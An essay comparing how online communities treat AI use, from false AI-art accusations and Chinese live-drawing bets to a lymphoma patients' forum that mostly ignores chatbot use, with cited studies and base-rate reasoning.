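People who are hostile to AI art often misjudge which art is AI-generated. In December 2022 a moderator banned an illustrator from r/Art, one of the largest art forums on Reddit, for posting a picture that looked AI-generated. The illustrator had painted it and offered to show the working files. The moderator replied that it made no difference and that the illustrator should "find a different style". Many Reddit users took the illustrator's side, and the moderators closed the forum to the public for a time.

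A year later, a YouTube commentator accused an illustrator of using AI for a picture that promoted the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. The publisher, Wizards of the Coast, said the picture was human work, and the commentator withdrew the accusation. Fans had some reason to be suspicious, because another artist had admitted a few months earlier to using AI on pictures for one of the game's books. In January 2024, Wizards denied that a promotional image for its card game *Magic: The Gathering* contained AI-generated parts, then admitted that it did.

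In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from the video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used generative AI during development. Nobody disputed that the makers had used AI images as temporary placeholders, or that some were in the game when it went on sale and were soon replaced. But the organisers had a rule against generative AI and said the studio had told them it used none. The game lost the prizes for breaking a condition of entry, not because the judges thought less of it. It kept its Game of the Year prize from the better-known Game Awards, whose organisers had no such rule.

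False accusations are likely whenever AI images are rare and hard to recognise. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an online experiment in which 12,500 participants correctly identified whether images were AI-generated about 62% of the time. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a forum are AI-generated and that viewers are right 62% of the time about both kinds. They will suspect 62 of the AI pictures and 342 of the human ones (900 × 0.38), so about 85% of the suspected pictures will be human work. Experienced artists probably do better, and most people keep weak suspicions to themselves. But even viewers who were right 90% of the time would suspect as many human pictures as AI ones (90 of each).

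Accusations of using AI don't affect all writers equally. Luccioni and LaCroix report that authors have lost book deals, prizes and jobs over suspicions that they used AI, and that Black and other nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately. Newcomers are also at greater risk because they have no established style to point to. Software doesn't solve the problem. Early studies found that AI detectors were biased against people writing in a second language.

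### Betting on a live drawing

Members of one Chinese art community buy and sell drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation, often of characters the customers invented. If someone suspects an artist of secretly using AI, the two can agree to settle the dispute with an *AI duidu*, or drawing bet, in which the artist has to draw a new picture live on camera. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries.

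Members of this community strongly discourage AI use and expect artists to oppose it publicly. An artist who never uses AI but has no interest in condemning it falls short of that expectation, and their silence could look suspicious. The interviews are better evidence of the expectation than of any punishment for silence. Customers mainly object to being deceived about the time and effort they are paying for. They also worry that an artist will feed their character designs into an AI model without asking.

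People begin to suspect an artist of using AI when they notice something odd, such as a necklace that breaks off halfway, an extra finger or a sudden change of style. Most people who have doubts say nothing. When one accuser spoke up, others said they had kept quiet because they feared the artist's fans. This resembles a spiral of silence, except that the silence protected the suspected artist. Artists who try to clear their name can make things worse. One posted a video of the drawing process, and an accuser took the lack of a rough draft as further evidence of AI.

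Either side can propose the bet. People may take an artist's refusal as a sign of guilt, though one accuser conceded that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". An accuser who refuses looks like a slanderer. The stake is usually two or three times the price of the artist's commissions, and an intermediary holds the money. In one case each side put up 800 yuan. Some people bet a public apology instead.

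Artists often learn what to draw only after the livestream begins, so they have no time to prepare an AI image. The camera shows the screen and sometimes the artist's hands and desk. Sessions typically last two hours, but some have lasted all night, and in one the artist could take only five minutes for a bathroom break. Audiences have ranged from three or four people to several thousand. One artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the result. Some artists leave lines they would normally correct, because a correction might look suspicious.

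Viewers then compare the new drawing with the disputed picture, looking for the same technique and even the same mistakes, and vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. Voters usually have to show that they are recognised artists or have spent money on commissions. In two of the votes that Shen and colleagues reproduce, 157 of 202 voters and 252 of 287 decided that the artist had used AI.

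Artists who lose the vote may be blacklisted and lose commissions. In some cases, so many people have reported an artist to a sales platform that it withdrew the artist's certification. Unlike most online insults, these penalties amount to stigma in Link and Phelan's sense. They are limited because an artist can open a new account or sell to customers who have never heard of the dispute. Abuse can follow even without a verdict. One accused artist whose bet was cancelled reported the harassment to the police, who opened a case for insult.

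The bet tests an artist's ability to draw such a picture and can't establish whether they drew the original. A skilled illustrator who used AI to save time could pass, and an honest one who draws badly in front of a crowd could fail. The rules can also be unclear. One accused artist thought finishing the drawing would be enough and learned otherwise only after losing. Most of the people interviewed knew the method was unreliable but valued it as a deterrent.

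None of the 17 had taken part in a bet that the artist won. Together they listed 20 bets, possibly with some duplicates. Accusers won ten, eight were cancelled, and two were still in progress. If artists won one in ten completed bets overall, a random sample of ten would still include no artist wins about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

This set wasn't random, either. The researchers recruited people who had posted about bets, and only three of the 17 had been accused themselves. Accusers who win have a reason to announce it, and artists who clear their name may prefer that everyone forget the matter. One interviewee guessed that "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever vindicated themselves. Another said that people seldom challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems, which would mean that most of the accused are guilty. But voters who were too ready to condemn would produce the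 same results, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without an independent record of how the artists made the disputed pictures.

### A patients' forum that mostly ignores AI

By contrast, members of House086, China's largest online forum for people with lymphoma and their families, usually don't comment on the AI when a poster mentions it. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) examined 337 threads that mentioned AI, all from after ChatGPT's release. For example, a patient might ask what a test result meant and mention what a chatbot had said about it. In 73.3% of the threads, nobody who replied commented on the AI. In 81.6%, members responded at least partly to what the poster needed, such as information or comfort.

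Some of this silence is unremarkable, because in about a fifth of the threads nobody addressed what the poster wanted. But in the 275 threads where members did address it, 68% still had no comment on AI. It made little difference whether the poster was favourable to AI (72.9% of threads drew no comment on it) or unfavourable (70.0%). The closest posters came to campaigning for AI was recommending a tool, and 44% of those threads got no useful response. On this forum, people who praise AI seem more likely to meet indifference than anger.

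In one thread, a patient who had lost their hair to chemotherapy joked about an AI-generated portrait that showed them with a full head of hair. Others in the thread replied warmly and wished the patient good health, though moderators in many art forums would have deleted the picture.

Members' silence about AI doesn't mean they approved of it. When they did discuss it, they were more often cautious than enthusiastic, and He thinks they avoided taking a clear position partly because doctors dislike patients' use of it. One member warned others never to confront a doctor with an AI's answer. Patients who use AI may therefore have a reputation to protect with their doctors, but not with one another.

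Members were also willing to blame AI without blaming the person who had used it, a leniency that an illustrator caught with a flawed AI picture could not expect. When a chatbot's reading of a blood test frightened one patient, another member suggested that it had misread the report. He then checked the image and found that the result was abnormal and that the chatbot had apparently read it correctly.

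He used a language model to classify the threads and was the only person who checked the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The search also found only threads that mentioned AI, so it would have missed any members who avoided mentioning AI because they expected a bad reaction. However, the cheerful tone of many posts makes widespread fear unlikely.

Several groups on Reddit are also relaxed about AI, but most of them formed around it. Liu and colleagues examined 112,735 conversations about AI in 80 creative subreddits from April 2022 to February 2025. People mostly discussed how to use the tools, and talk of ethics surged only around major events. These subreddits included forums for users of ChatGPT and several image generators, so the result doesn't show that painters on Reddit mostly discuss how to use AI.

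Question-and-answer communities are divided over AI. Pang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). They found that users turned to AI for convenience but still preferred human communities for complicated questions or those where trust mattered. The subreddits r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience have banned AI-written answers. In 2023, volunteer moderators on the Stack Exchange network went on strike, partly because the company had restricted their power to remove answers they suspected were AI-written. The company argued that the moderators were punishing too many innocent people.

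### Why some communities mind more than others

A community's hostility to AI might depend on whether its members sell the kind of work AI imitates, whether AI posts compete for attention, and whether members gain standing through effort and skill. The table roughly classifies the communities described above.

| Community | Members sell what AI imitates | AI posts compete for scarce attention | What earns standing | Usual response to AI |
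|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese art commissions | Yes | To some extent | Skill and effort | Accusations, bets, blacklists |
| General art subreddits | Some do | Yes | Skill and effort | Often a ban or conditions |
| Expert question-and-answer forums | Rarely | Yes | Knowledge and careful answers | Bans in some |
| AI art subreddits | Rarely | No, they exist for AI posts | Good results from AI | Welcome or compulsory |
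| Lymphoma patients' forum | No | Very little so far | Experience of the illness | Mostly none |

The art community and the patients' forum are both Chinese, so nationality can't explain why they differ. Age might explain part of it. Shen and colleagues interviewed people aged 18 to 32, most of them students, while many lymphoma patients are much older. But young people on Reddit also run forums devoted to AI art, so youth alone doesn't make a group hostile to AI.

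Money clearly matters in the commission community, where an artist who secretly uses AI can take on more work and undercut the others. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the people who answer questions on r/AskHistorians are unpaid. Their time is limited, and while anyone can post an AI-written answer about medieval taxation in seconds, a historian may need half an hour to find the mistake in it. The patients' forum has no comparable burden. After January 2025, it had about 17 threads a month that mentioned AI, most of them from patients or relatives with a real question.

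If people earn status through effort, that would explain why others mind AI pictures even when they like them. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred AI-generated images overall, but rated images lower when they *believed* AI had generated them. In an art forum, praise for a picture is partly praise for the years of practice behind it, so someone who posts an AI picture without a label gets praise they haven't earned. On the patients' forum, people gain respect by having lived through chemotherapy and helping others through it, and asking a chatbot about a blood test doesn't lessen that respect.

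These features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from a handful of communities which matters most. A commission site could learn more by letting artists sell clearly labeled AI-assisted work. The labels should make the hostility fade if customers mainly object to deception, but do little if artists are mainly worried about their income.

How strict a forum's rules are may also depend on who writes them. Pang and colleagues speculate that the most active members of question-and-answer communities want strict rules on AI, while people who mostly read are content to let good answers win. Moderators are among the most active members of any forum. A ban may therefore reflect the views of a committed minority rather than those of the thousands of readers who don't mind AI but never say so.

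Explaining why groups object to AI use doesn't explain why some also expect members to take a side. Where nobody can reliably detect AI, members may treat a public statement against it as a sign that an artist is honest. This would explain why the expectation is so strong among people who buy drawings from strangers, and why patients, who have no reason to hide chatbot use from one another, don't seem to share it. Such a statement is a poor test of honesty, though, because an artist who secretly uses AI can make it too.
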